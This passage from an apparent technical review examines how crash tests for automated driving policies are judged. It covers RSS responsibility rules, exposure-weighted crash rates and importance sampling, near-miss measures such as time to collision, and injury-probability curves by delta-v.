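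Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a good reason not to blame a car that brakes unnecessarily and is hit from behind. A driver must be ready for the car ahead to brake for reasons that nobody behind can see, such as an animal on the road. If the rule depended on whether the braking was necessary, the following driver could not work out a safe distance in advance. However, a developer looking for defects should not assume a policy is sound just because the rule doesn't blame it.

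RSS also doesn't measure how much a driver's behaviour contributed to what happened. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. They propose a measure based on the accelerations that remain open to another road user without a collision. If F is the size of that set of options and F_expected is its size when the first road user behaves as expected, the first road user's causal responsibility is

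(F_expected − F) / F_expected.

A positive value means that the behaviour took options away, and a negative value means that it added some.

In one example from George and colleagues, two road users are on crossing paths, and each is expected to keep the same speed. If one slows down, it blocks the other's path for longer and gets a score of 0.1. If it speeds up, it clears the way and gets −0.2. George and colleagues did not apply RSS to this example, but RSS compares poorly here. It requires a driver without priority who is in danger at a junction to brake after the response time, so speeding up to clear the junction would break the rules even if it gave the other driver more room. The duty to escape doesn't permit speeding up either, because an escape may not contradict the basic response.

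Their measure can also divide responsibility. When a rear vehicle accelerates into one that is gently slowing down, the front vehicle gets a score of 0.2 for the collision. RSS always permits gentle braking, so under it the front driver would bear no responsibility.

The alternative has problems too. If two road users close in on a stationary one from both sides, each scores zero because the other would have hit it anyway. The scores also depend on what the tester counts as expected behaviour, which George and colleagues suggest RSS could define for vehicles. RSS could then set the standard, and the measure could show how much a departure from it mattered.

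Hasuo defends RSS as a kind of contract. Each driver accepts certain limits and may rely on others to keep to them, so whoever breaks the contract is liable for a crash. This clarifies the limits of a manufacturer's responsibility, which Hasuo considers important for bringing automated vehicles to market. The safety proof is fully rigorous, but the step from the formulas to everyday responsibility is not, because the five rules are informal. Hasuo acknowledges that this step is an informal argument.

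A manufacturer also has an interest in a rule that clears its cars of blame whenever they comply with it. Xiao and colleagues use RSS as one of several cross-checks on the crashes from their generator, CARS, which is more cautious than relying on RSS alone.

Some of the remaining gaps can be fixed. Hasuo describes an extension of RSS in which the rear car may swerve as well as brake, which shortens the safe distance. He also suggests taking turn signals into account, since a driver who has seen a car indicate should be better prepared for it to pull in. In the 12 m cut-in, an indicator a second before the drift would give the policy time to open a gap. However, each driving situation needs its own rule and proof, and the existing set is far from complete. If a generated crash happens in a situation without a rule, the tester has to rely on a rerun or on human judgement.

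## How likely the other road users' behaviour is

A crash can pass all the earlier tests and still depend on driving that people almost never do. RSS classifies a cut-in the same way whether it happens every day or once in a century. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a traffic prior, which is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to human road users' behaviour. The tester also needs the exposure, or how often the situation arises per kilometre or hour of real driving.

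A tester can use a prior over driving behaviour as a cut-off, rejecting every adversary whose driving is too improbable and counting the remaining crashes equally. Alternatively, the tester can keep every crash and weight it by how often it would happen, so that the weights add up to an estimated crash rate.

The cut-in example shows the difference. The frequencies in this table are invented for illustration, and the policy does nothing in all three cases.

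| Gap at entry | Cut-ins per million km | Share of the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 100 | 90.8% |
| 12 m | 10 | 9.1% |
| 3.5 m | 0.1 | 0.1% |

If a search produced each crash once, the three would appear equally important. When the crashes are weighted by exposure, nearly all the risk comes from the one at 20 m, which is also the easiest to avoid. Excluding cut-ins rarer than one per million kilometres would remove only the crash at 3.5 m and barely change the estimated rate.

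### How STRIVE penalises improbable driving

The crash generator STRIVE applies its prior during the search. As described earlier, it encodes each vehicle's future motion as a list of numbers, z, and adjusts the lists until the ego vehicle crashes. For the other vehicles, Rempe and colleagues minimise the sum of four terms:

L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll.

The first term pulls the other vehicles towards the ego vehicle. It adds up the squared distance between each vehicle i and the ego vehicle at each time t, multiplied by a weight

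δ(i,t) = exp(−distance) / (sum of exp(−distance) over all vehicles and times).

The weights add up to 1, and most of the total goes to the vehicle and moment closest to a collision. The second term penalises improbable motion:

L_prior = −(1/N) × sum over vehicles of γ_i log p(z_i), where γ_i = 1 − sum over times of δ(i,t).

N is the number of vehicles, and p(z_i) is the probability density that the traffic model gives to a vehicle's list. The third term penalises departures from the recorded motion and uses the same γ. The fourth penalises driving off the road and collisions among the other vehicles.

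Suppose that, at a single moment, there are two other vehicles, one 1 m from the ego vehicle and the other 6 m away. The δ weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so γ is 0.007 for the near vehicle and 0.993 for the far one. The program penalises improbable driving at almost full strength for the far vehicle, a bystander, and at less than 1% of full strength for the near one, the adversary. Rempe and colleagues needed to weaken the penalty on the adversary because their training recordings contained no collisions.

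The adversary must still obey a simple model of how a car steers, and its search starts from a recorded drive. But the prior mostly keeps the surrounding traffic plausible, and it is only weak evidence that people would drive as the adversary did.

Rempe and colleagues also compared how the adversary drove in STRIVE and in their simpler generator, which has no learned traffic model. They compared the scenes in which both generators caused a crash with the replayed driver.

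| Measure of the adversary's driving | Simpler generator | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Distance to the most similar recorded drive | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Collisions with areas that are not drivable | 16.5% | 10.8% |

The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability density, so a lower number means more probable driving. Rempe and colleagues computed both figures, 323 and 963, with STRIVE's own traffic model, so the large gap between them is not decisive. The distance to recorded drives does not come from that model's probabilities, and on this measure STRIVE is better by only about a quarter.

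The figures can rank the two generators, but they don't measure how often either kind of adversary would appear on a road. A difference of 639.5 in the logarithm corresponds to a factor of about 10²⁷⁸, and no manoeuvre in traffic is that much rarer than another.

### Where to put the cut-off

SaFeR uses a stricter filter that limits the adversary at each half-second step to the 20 most probable of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Cui and colleagues also tried other set sizes.

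| Combinations allowed | Collision rate | Solution rate | Difference from real speeds | Difference from real accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

The last two columns use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Cui and colleagues chose a set size of 20 because a smaller set produced few collisions and a larger one made the driving much less realistic. This is a sensible compromise for a generator, but halving the set would have cut the reported collision rate from 76.1% to 20.3%. The number 20 also doesn't correspond to any particular level of exposure.

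Combinations with similar ranks can have very different probabilities. If the traffic model assigns a probability close to 1 to a car continuing straight ahead, the twentieth most probable combination could be a one-in-a-million swerve, while at a busy junction the twenty-first could be quite ordinary.

A filter on single steps also does not limit how improbable the whole drive can be. Suppose that at each of 12 steps, covering six seconds, the adversary picks an option with a probability of 1%, where a typical driver's choice has a probability of 10%. Each step could pass the filter, but the adversary's whole drive would be a trillion times less probable than the typical one.

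Some studies avoid probabilities and measure realism as distance from the recording. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the road user whose behaviour keeps a recorded scene safe, for instance by waiting at a junction, and changes that behaviour. In long simulations, its collision rate was 22.7%, compared with 12.3% for the strongest rival method. Its average displacement error, which measures how far the simulated positions are from the recorded ones, was also lower, at 1.88 m compared with 2.09 m. But a car that turned left where the recorded driver turned right would have a large error even if the turn was ordinary, and a drift of less than 2 m can put a car in the path of oncoming traffic.

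### The most likely way to fail

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. Lee (2018) introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and used it to test a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system for near mid-air collisions. A program controls the surroundings step by step and uses reinforcement learning to find actions that lead to a failure without being too unlikely.

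In the crosswalk experiment by Corso and colleagues, the search lost points at each step according to how unusual the pedestrian's movement and the sensor noise were. If time ran out without a crash, it lost another 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between the car and the pedestrian, whereas a crash brought no further penalty. This scoring favoured finding a crash first, and then finding the least unusual way to cause one.

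They measured how unusual an action was by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average action relative to how much actions normally vary. This is related to probability but not equivalent to it. If actions follow a normal distribution, one action at distance 3 is penalised as much as three at distance 1, but the three milder actions are together about 20 times as probable. The search can therefore favour a single violent movement over a more likely series of small ones.

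Searching for likely failures does not exclude crashes that the policy could not have avoided. In a second experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues counted any approach within 0.5 m as a failure. The search kept finding one situation, in which the front car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it. This scores well for likelihood because it requires nothing unusual from anyone. They tried to reduce the repetition by rewarding failures whose paths differed from those already found.

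A search may also miss the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than an older search method, Monte Carlo tree search. A failure that looks improbable may therefore have a more common version that a better search would find. Many unlikely crashes can also add up to more risk than one likelier crash. A thousand different crashes with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each carry ten times the total risk of a single crash with a probability of 10⁻⁶.

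### Turning crashes into a rate

The failure probability defined at the start is the sum of p(x) c(x) over all scenarios x, where p(x) is the probability of x in real traffic and c(x) is 1 if the policy crashes in x and 0 otherwise.

The simplest way to estimate the probability P of a crash is to draw scenarios at random from p and count the crashes. Estimating P with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(Pε²) runs, which is a great many when crashes are rare. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a probability of 0.001 and an error of 1%, which takes 10 million runs.

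Importance sampling reduces the number. The tester draws scenarios from a search distribution q that produces more crashes, then corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

sum of p(x) c(x) = sum of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x).

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q. With n sampled scenarios, the estimate is therefore

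(1/n) × sum of w(x) c(x), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

If the search produces a scenario 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.001. This correction works only if the search can produce every crash that could happen in real traffic. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) writes this condition as q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) is positive and a crash can happen, where q(x) is the probability of scenario x in the search and p(x) is its probability in real traffic. If the adversary can never brake suddenly in front of the ego vehicle, the estimate leaves out all crashes of that kind.

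Suppose a tester samples 10,000 scenarios and 3,000 end in a crash. Of these, 2,970 have a weight of 0.00001 and 30 have a weight of 0.01. The estimated crash probability is

(2,970 × 0.00001 + 30 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 0.3297 / 10,000 ≈ 0.000033.

The collision rate among the sampled scenarios is 30%, about 9,000 times the estimated rate. The 30 heavily weighted crashes make up 1% of the total but 91% of the estimate. If each scenario covers 1 km, the policy would crash about once every 30,000 km.

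The estimate is also less certain than one that depended equally on all 3,000 crashes, because it depends mostly on 30 of them. Its standard error is about 17%. If chance had produced 20 of these more heavily weighted crashes instead of 30, with the total still 3,000, the estimate would have been 0.000023. The method still reduces the number of runs needed, since sampling from ordinary traffic would take about 1.1 million runs to match this precision.

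The weights should average close to 1 over all 10,000 scenarios, including those without a crash, so a very different average suggests a problem. The tester can also add up the weights within each group of similar crashes to estimate how much that group contributes to the rate. That total is a better guide to priorities than the weight of a single crash, which depends on how often the search produced crashes like it.

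### Estimates from simulated highways and cities

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to complete driving systems. They simulated a 2 km stretch of I-80 in California, with five other cars driven by neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The search could change the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as 404 numbers in the network that controlled their driving. It boxed in the ego vehicle and sped up the cars behind by about 20%.

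A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a driving policy that did not use cameras.

| Threshold | 1.3 million ordinary runs | 100,000 ordinary runs | 100,000 runs with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
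| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

For the rarest events, importance sampling was more precise than the same number of ordinary runs. At 0.19 seconds, however, its estimate was about a fifth below that of the large ordinary sample, a gap of roughly 2.5 standard errors, while the small ordinary sample's estimate nearly matched the large one's. The researchers had tuned the search for events below 0.14 seconds, so it may have undersampled some of the more common ones. Missing a few heavily weighted scenarios usually makes an estimate too low, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

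O'Kelly and colleagues argue that any list of crashes for which the vehicle is not responsible will be incomplete and subjective, and that a tester can avoid the problem by asking how likely a crash is instead of who is to blame. This works for estimating risk, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to repair, because a likely crash may be one that no policy could have avoided.

Later work changed ordinary traffic only at critical moments. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that a few well-placed adversarial manoeuvres could greatly reduce the test miles without biasing the result. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the background vehicles with reinforcement learning, using only safety-critical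 data. Michigan Engineering (2023) says this allows test vehicles to encounter more rare events in less time. The reported gain in efficiency was 1,000 to 100,000 times.

The two-part assessment by Liu and colleagues continues this line of work. At each step, their program scores every manoeuvre available to the surrounding vehicles by multiplying two numbers, the manoeuvre's probability in ordinary traffic and the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. A model of human driving stands in for the policy in the second number. The program then makes dangerous manoeuvres more probable for the vehicle with the highest total score, while the others drive as usual. (The printed formula for the new probabilities does not add up to 1 and is probably incomplete.)

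The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step. If a cut-in has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in ordinary traffic and the program raises it to 1 in 100, the run's weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000. Vehicles that drive as usual contribute a factor of 1.

This method produced the estimate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware.Universe, based on around 3,500 test runs that took about 936 hours. That is about one crash every 330 miles, which ordinary simulation could also measure. Estimating the rate with an error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or some 33,000 simulated miles. For a policy that crashes as often as the average human driver, it would take about 33 million miles, so importance sampling becomes more useful as policies improve.

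### Probabilities in the rare tail

In the example with 10,000 scenarios, the estimate depends on the probability that the traffic model assigns to the other road users' behaviour in 30 crashes. If the model makes that behaviour ten times too probable, the correct estimate is 0.000006 instead of 0.000033. If it makes the behaviour ten times too improbable, the correct estimate is 0.0003. The standard error is the same either way because it measures only random variation in the sample, and running more simulations cannot correct the model.

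Such errors are likely because learned models have the least data about rare behaviour. For example, STRIVE's traffic model extrapolates from uneventful driving when it assigns probabilities to the seconds before a crash.

Researchers can model rare behaviour more accurately if they have records of real crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports that a learned traffic model produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre at one roundabout, compared with a real rate of 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. The types and severity of the crashes also resembled those in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence that a learned model can reproduce rare events, but it comes from a single well-documented site, and an accurate overall crash rate does not guarantee that the model gives each manoeuvre the right probability.

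Liu and colleagues rely on research into the causes of crashes. At each step of their simulation, a driver has a certain probability of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types matches real statistics, changing each probability by no more than a factor of two per round.

Other projects start from real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which retrieves crash records that fit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) used human crash data to raise collision rates in one-way traffic from 1.7–4.5% to 7.9–20%. Crash records are a good source of plausible adversaries, but they leave out the times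 people drove the same way without crashing. To calculate crash rates from these records, a tester also needs to know how many kilometres people drove.

### Comparing the densities of long drives

Positions and accelerations are continuous, so a traffic model gives them probability densities instead of probabilities. A density depends on the units, and the density of a whole drive also depends on the number of time steps and vehicles. The same drive can have a very different density if it is recorded ten times a second instead of twice. A density cut-off is therefore meaningful only for drives with the same length, units, time step and number of vehicles.

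Importance sampling weights avoid the problem of units because p and q have the same units, which cancel. But each weight is a product of many ratios, so small differences compound. Suppose a search slightly changes the behaviour of 10 vehicles over 100 steps, so that each of the 1,000 ratios is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9. The average weight is exactly 1, but a typical weight is only about 0.007. A few rare runs with very large weights raise the average to 1, and a moderate sample will probably contain none of them.

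O'Kelly and colleagues kept the ratios stable by limiting how far the search could move from ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes the other solution, drawing only the critical variables from the search distribution and the rest from ordinary traffic. In the example, changing 5 of the 1,000 actions instead of all of them would keep every weight between 0.59 and 1.61.

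### Traffic that changes around automated vehicles

A prior learned from recordings of human drivers describes how people behave around other human drivers. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their highway data do not show how people interact with automated vehicles. If drivers learn that a driverless car always brakes for them, they may pull in closer. With the invented cut-in frequencies, making the 12 m case ten times as common would raise the do-nothing policy's crash rate from 110 to 200 per million kilometres, with no change to the policy.

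The policy also influences how often it encounters dangerous behaviour. Liu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stays in another car's blind spot, which makes a cut-in more likely. A test that starts every scene from a recorded position misses this effect, because the recorded driver, not the policy, chose the position. Continuous simulation can include it, but only if the simulated drivers respond to the policy as people would. The traffic model in Liu and colleagues' assessment bases each action on the current situation alone, so it cannot represent a driver who becomes impatient after a minute behind a slow car.

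### Keeping improbable crashes as diagnostic evidence

A policy that ignores a rare cut-in at 12 m may also ignore a common one at 20 m, so a crash in the rare case is useful evidence even if that exact manoeuvre never recurs. Discarding the crash because of its low probability would also rely heavily on the traffic model's estimates for rare behaviour, which are its least reliable.

Liu and colleagues' competence test is meant to certify that a vehicle can handle the whole range of a situation such as a cut-in. They therefore choose cases from every risk class except the trivial and the infeasible, and do not select them by how often they occur. When a vehicle passes a case, they assume it would probably pass similar ones, and they count a narrower range of cases as similar when the case is harder.

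Likelihood still matters for deciding what to repair first. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a developer who worked only on improbable crashes could miss most of the problem. To find out whether the defect behind an improbable crash also affects everyday traffic, the tester can make the adversary's driving gradually more ordinary and rerun the scene each time to see whether the policy still crashes.

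Exposure also determines whether a repair does more harm than good. The tuning by Rempe and colleagues cut the collision rate by 17.2 percentage points in difficult scenes but raised it by 1.4 points in ordinary ones. If these figures carried over to the road, the tuning would reduce collisions overall only if difficult scenes made up more than about 7.5% of the policy's driving.

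## When a near miss counts as a failure

All the tests so far apply only after a collision, so they can't identify a policy that avoids one by luck. Suppose the ego vehicle does nothing after the cut-in at 12 m, but the other driver notices and returns to their own lane after 1.4 seconds. By then the cars are 0.8 m apart and would have touched a tenth of a second later, yet the run is a success if only collisions count as failures.

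Surrogate safety measures quantify danger without requiring a crash. Road safety researchers used them long before self-driving cars because, as *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) explains, crashes are rare and random, and crash reports leave out much of what led to the crash. Near misses happen far more often, so a few hours of traffic or simulation can provide enough to study.

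### Three measures of danger

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed its motion. When one car follows another, it is

TTC = d / v,

where d is the gap and v is the closing speed. Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to paths that cross. It is

PET = t₂ − t₁,

where t₁ is the moment the first road user leaves the crossing zone and t₂ is the moment the second one arrives. The required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact if the car ahead kept its speed:

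a = v² / (2d).

For the cut-in example, with a closing speed of 8 m/s, the values when the other car enters the lane are as follows.

| Gap at entry | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.5 s | 1.6 m/s² |
| 12 m | 1.5 s | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.5 m | 0.44 s | 9.1 m/s² |

Required deceleration is easier to interpret than TTC because it can be compared directly with what brakes can do. At a closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 30 m, TTC is again 1.5 seconds, but the car needs to brake at 6.7 m/s² instead of 2.7 m/s². Neither measure detects tailgating. A car 2 m behind another at the same speed has no closing speed, so its TTC is infinite and its required deceleration is zero.

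At junctions, researchers often use a two-dimensional time to collision (TTC), which is based on the distance between the outlines of two vehicles along the direction of their relative motion. It still misses some close calls. If both vehicles hold their speeds and the ego vehicle crosses 0.1 seconds after the other has cleared its path, they are never on course to collide, so TTC stays infinite. The post-encroachment time (PET) of 0.1 seconds does show the danger, but it can only be measured after the event.

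### Near misses in scores and in searches

Karnchanachari and colleagues compute the TTC term in nuPlan's score by projecting the ego vehicle and other road users forward at their current speed and heading. They check objects in front and crossing traffic, and also objects to the side when the ego vehicle is changing lanes or in a junction. The term is pass or fail and has a weight of 5 out of 16 in the average. An otherwise perfect policy drops from 1 to 0.69 if TTC falls below the bound, whether it nearly hit the other car or fell only slightly below the bound.

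The TTC check flags many scenes that the at-fault collision rule does not. In the nuPlan challenge, the best planner in simulation with replayed traffic failed the TTC check in 7.5% of scenes, while its collision score implies at-fault collisions in at most 2.4%. However, the check ignores cars behind the ego vehicle, so a policy that brakes for no reason and is nearly hit from behind loses no points for it. Karnchanachari and colleagues describe the scoring as an initial, hand-tuned proposal and acknowledge that it rewards conservative driving.

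A crash search can also target near misses. FREA rewards its adversary for reaching a point on the ego vehicle's route, gives it nothing for hitting the ego vehicle, and penalizes it for hitting any other car. Chen and colleagues found that this produced more near misses than CARLA's ordinary traffic, by both TTC and PET. Training against FREA's adversaries reduced crashes on only one of the two maps. On that map, a policy trained against them crashed in 3% of ordinary test runs, compared with 11% for one trained in ordinary traffic. On the other map, the figures were 40% and 39%.

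*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. A genetic algorithm first changes the other cars' speeds and manoeuvres to produce as many conflicts with the ego vehicle as possible. The program then takes the scene with the most conflicts and shortens the time between the vehicles' arrivals until they collide.

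In tests of Baidu's Apollo driving system on a straight road with two other cars, the new method found 310 collisions of 11 types on average in 1,600 search steps. AV-Fuzzer, which selects scenes by how close the cars come, found almost as many collisions (302) but only 5 types, because it kept returning to the same pattern. Without the conflict stage, the new method found 197 collisions of 7 types. These results support using conflicts to find a wider range of failures, but a conflict in this sense is not itself a failure. For example, a car following another at a normal two-second distance meets the definition, because it reaches each place two seconds after the car ahead.

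### Low values from a policy that was already yielding

Nishiyama and colleagues looked at near misses as well as the crashes described earlier. They simulated the junction where an oncoming car turns across the ego vehicle's path, with other drivers who behaved much alike. They recorded the lowest two-dimensional TTC in each run and replayed some of the runs where it was small. In many of these, the ego vehicle was already yielding to a car that turned without slowing down, so the policy had acted correctly and the other driver caused the low TTC.

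The paper gives no count of these cases, and its simulated ego vehicle was very slow, so the finding does not show how common such false alarms are at normal speeds. But the arithmetic of the cut-in shows that the problem does not depend on speed. If a car pulls in 12 m ahead at a closing speed of 8 m/s, TTC starts at 1.5 seconds, and no braking can raise the lowest value above that. Suppose instead that the car pulls in 20 m ahead at the same closing speed, and the policy does nothing. If the car leaves the lane after one second, the gap has shrunk to 12 m and the lowest TTC is again 1.5 seconds. The lowest TTC is therefore the same for a perfect response to the first cut-in as for no response to the second.

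If a different policy gets a milder outcome in the same scene, that is weak evidence that the original near miss was a failure, because slowing down earlier makes almost any near miss milder. Nishiyama and colleagues call their avoidability check "not appropriate" for near misses because a policy that is already driving safely does not always need to avoid them. They leave the definition of a relevant near miss to future work.

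### Whether near misses predict crashes

Using near misses to estimate risk assumes that they relate to crashes in a stable way. Early methods multiplied the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes the alternative, extreme value theory, which hydrologists and financial analysts also use to estimate events more extreme than any in their data. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to PET at urban junctions to estimate right-angle collisions without crash records.

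In the common "peak over threshold" version, the analyst keeps only events with a TTC below some threshold and fits a curve to how far below it they fall. The curve has a scale σ, which describes the spread, and a shape ξ, which describes how quickly the tail thins out. With TTC multiplied by −1, so that larger values are more dangerous and zero is a collision, the probability that such an event is a crash is

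R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where u is the threshold, also multiplied by −1. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds, so that u is −1.5, and σ is 0.4. If ξ is −0.2, about 1 event in 1,000 is a crash. If ξ is −0.1, about 9 in 1,000 are. A small difference in the shape of the curve, which the analyst estimates from a limited number of events, changes the predicted number of crashes ninefold.

The method still agreed with real crash records in one recent test. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026, *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*) simulated the morning peak at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, using a standard rule-based driver model and a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The crash frequencies they extrapolated from the network's conflicts were in line with police records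 for 2021–2023. The rule-based model's conflicts did not allow meaningful predictions, presumably because the researchers had not calibrated it to each junction.

Counting the crashes the network generated also gave poor predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that current learned models can reproduce conflicts realistically but not yet crashes, so testers have reason to trust near misses in learned traffic more than collisions.

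Agreement with the records was a weak test. If a junction had three crashes in three years, the 95% confidence interval for its annual rate runs from 0.2 to 2.9, so a wide range of predictions would fit. The test also covered human traffic at particular places, not the failures of a driving policy. Data from automated vehicles are beginning to appear. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used perception data from these vehicles to estimate crash risk on road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

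*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that surrogate measures can reliably rank severity but not estimate absolute risk, because the correlation between near misses and crashes varies with the context, the threshold and the study design. Extreme value theory does not solve this, because its assumptions about the tail are hard to verify. In an adversarial search, the frequency of near misses also depends on how the search works, so a curve fitted to them without correcting for exposure will estimate the crash rate under the search rather than on the road.

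### Choosing a threshold

No agreed value of TTC marks the start of danger. *Simulating the Unseen* points out that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) tested Apollo in rear-end situations based on Chinese crash records and sorted the results by lowest TTC into near-crash (up to 0.5 seconds), high risk (up to 1 second), risk (up to 2 seconds) and risk-free (above 2 seconds). By these bands, the cut-in at 12 m can never be risk-free, however well the policy drives.

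The choice of threshold has a large effect on the number of failures counted. In the highway simulation by O'Kelly and colleagues, moving the threshold from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds made dangerous runs 150 times as common. Statistical methods can set the threshold from the data by finding the point beyond which the extreme value curve fits well. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) calls this an improvement on arbitrary values but argues that drivers may change their behaviour at a different point. Neither an arbitrary threshold nor a statistical one can show whether the policy made a mistake.

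### A rule based on the ego vehicle's own action

A tester can use the threshold only to select near misses for inspection, and then judge what the ego vehicle did. A workable rule is to count a near miss as a failure if TTC or PET fell below a stated value and at least one of these was true:

- The ego vehicle created the conflict, for example by pulling into a gap that was too small.
- The ego vehicle had not begun to brake as hard as the situation required, or to steer clear, within a stated delay after the danger became visible.

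The delay can come from a reference driver. The table uses the 0.75-second delay of the Fuzzy Safety Model and a TTC threshold of 2 seconds.

| Situation | Lowest TTC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in at 20 m; the policy does nothing and the other car leaves after 1 s | 1.5 s | Failure |
| Cut-in at 12 m; the policy brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.5 s | 1.0 s | Not a failure |
| The ego vehicle cuts in 12 m ahead of a car that is 8 m/s faster, and that car brakes in time | 1.5 s or less | Failure |

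Under the rule, the policy with the lowest TTC that can be read with certainty from the table passes, and the policy that did nothing fails. The yielding policy in Nishiyama and colleagues' junction also passes.

The verdict in the first row depends on the delay. With the Japanese driver's delay of 1.15 seconds, the other car leaves the lane before the policy has to act, so the policy passes even if it avoided a crash only by luck. The tester can check for this by rerunning the scene with the other car held in the lane. If the policy still does nothing, it hits the car 2.5 seconds after the cut-in, and the tests for crashes apply.

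Other mistakes are harder to catch. A policy that was already slowing for a red light when the car pulled in satisfies the rule even if it never detected the car. Tailgating does not reach the threshold until the car in front brakes, so catching it earlier requires a separate limit on following distance. The rule also measures time from when the danger becomes visible, so a policy that was driving too fast for the conditions still passes if it then brakes promptly.

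## Weighting crashes by the injury they would cause

Most of the tests so far count a scrape at walking pace and a fatal impact as one crash each. To find out how much harm a policy would do, a tester has to estimate how badly each crash would hurt the people involved. Testers usually calculate delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact, and then read the probability of injury from a curve fitted to real crashes.

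### From closing speed to probability of injury

If one car runs into the back of another and they do not bounce apart, both end up at the same speed. Because the impact conserves momentum, the ego vehicle's delta-v is

closing speed × m_other / (m_ego + m_other),

where m stands for mass. Two cars of equal mass each have a delta-v of half the closing speed. The European Commission notes that one car may well weigh three times as much as another. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the lighter car would then have a delta-v of 6 m/s and the heavier one 2 m/s. Any rebound makes both values larger.

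The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). A person's worst injury gives the maximum score, MAIS, and MAIS3+ means that this injury was at least serious. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves to American crash records from 2010 to 2015. For frontal crashes, the probability that an occupant suffers an MAIS3+ injury or dies is

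p = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9774 − 0.1620 D)),

where D is delta-v in miles per hour. The probability reaches 10% at 29.5 mph (47 km/h), which corresponds to a closing speed of 95 km/h between equal cars. At the same delta-v, Wang's curve for rear-end crashes gives only 6%.

Many researchers use 10% as the limit of acceptable risk. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) explains that there is no common definition of a life-changing injury, and that some deaths will still occur below this limit.

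Pedestrians reach the limit at much lower speeds than people in cars. *TARGET setting for high severity collisions* puts the limit at an impact speed of 34 km/h for pedestrians and 49 km/h for cyclists and motorcyclists. For people in cars, the limits are closing speeds of 73 km/h when another car hits their side of the vehicle, 99 km/h in a frontal collision and 126 km/h in a rear-end collision. Autoliv, which makes seat belts and airbags, puts the pedestrian limit lower, at 25 km/h.

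The closing speed of 8 m/s (28.8 km/h) in the cut-in example lies between the two estimates for pedestrians, so a pedestrian hit at that speed would have very roughly a 10% risk of serious injury. By Wang's frontal curve, an occupant of a car that hits another of equal mass at the same closing speed has a 0.4% risk, about 25 times lower. Wang did not restrict the sample to people wearing seat belts, so the gap between a pedestrian and a belted occupant is probably wider.

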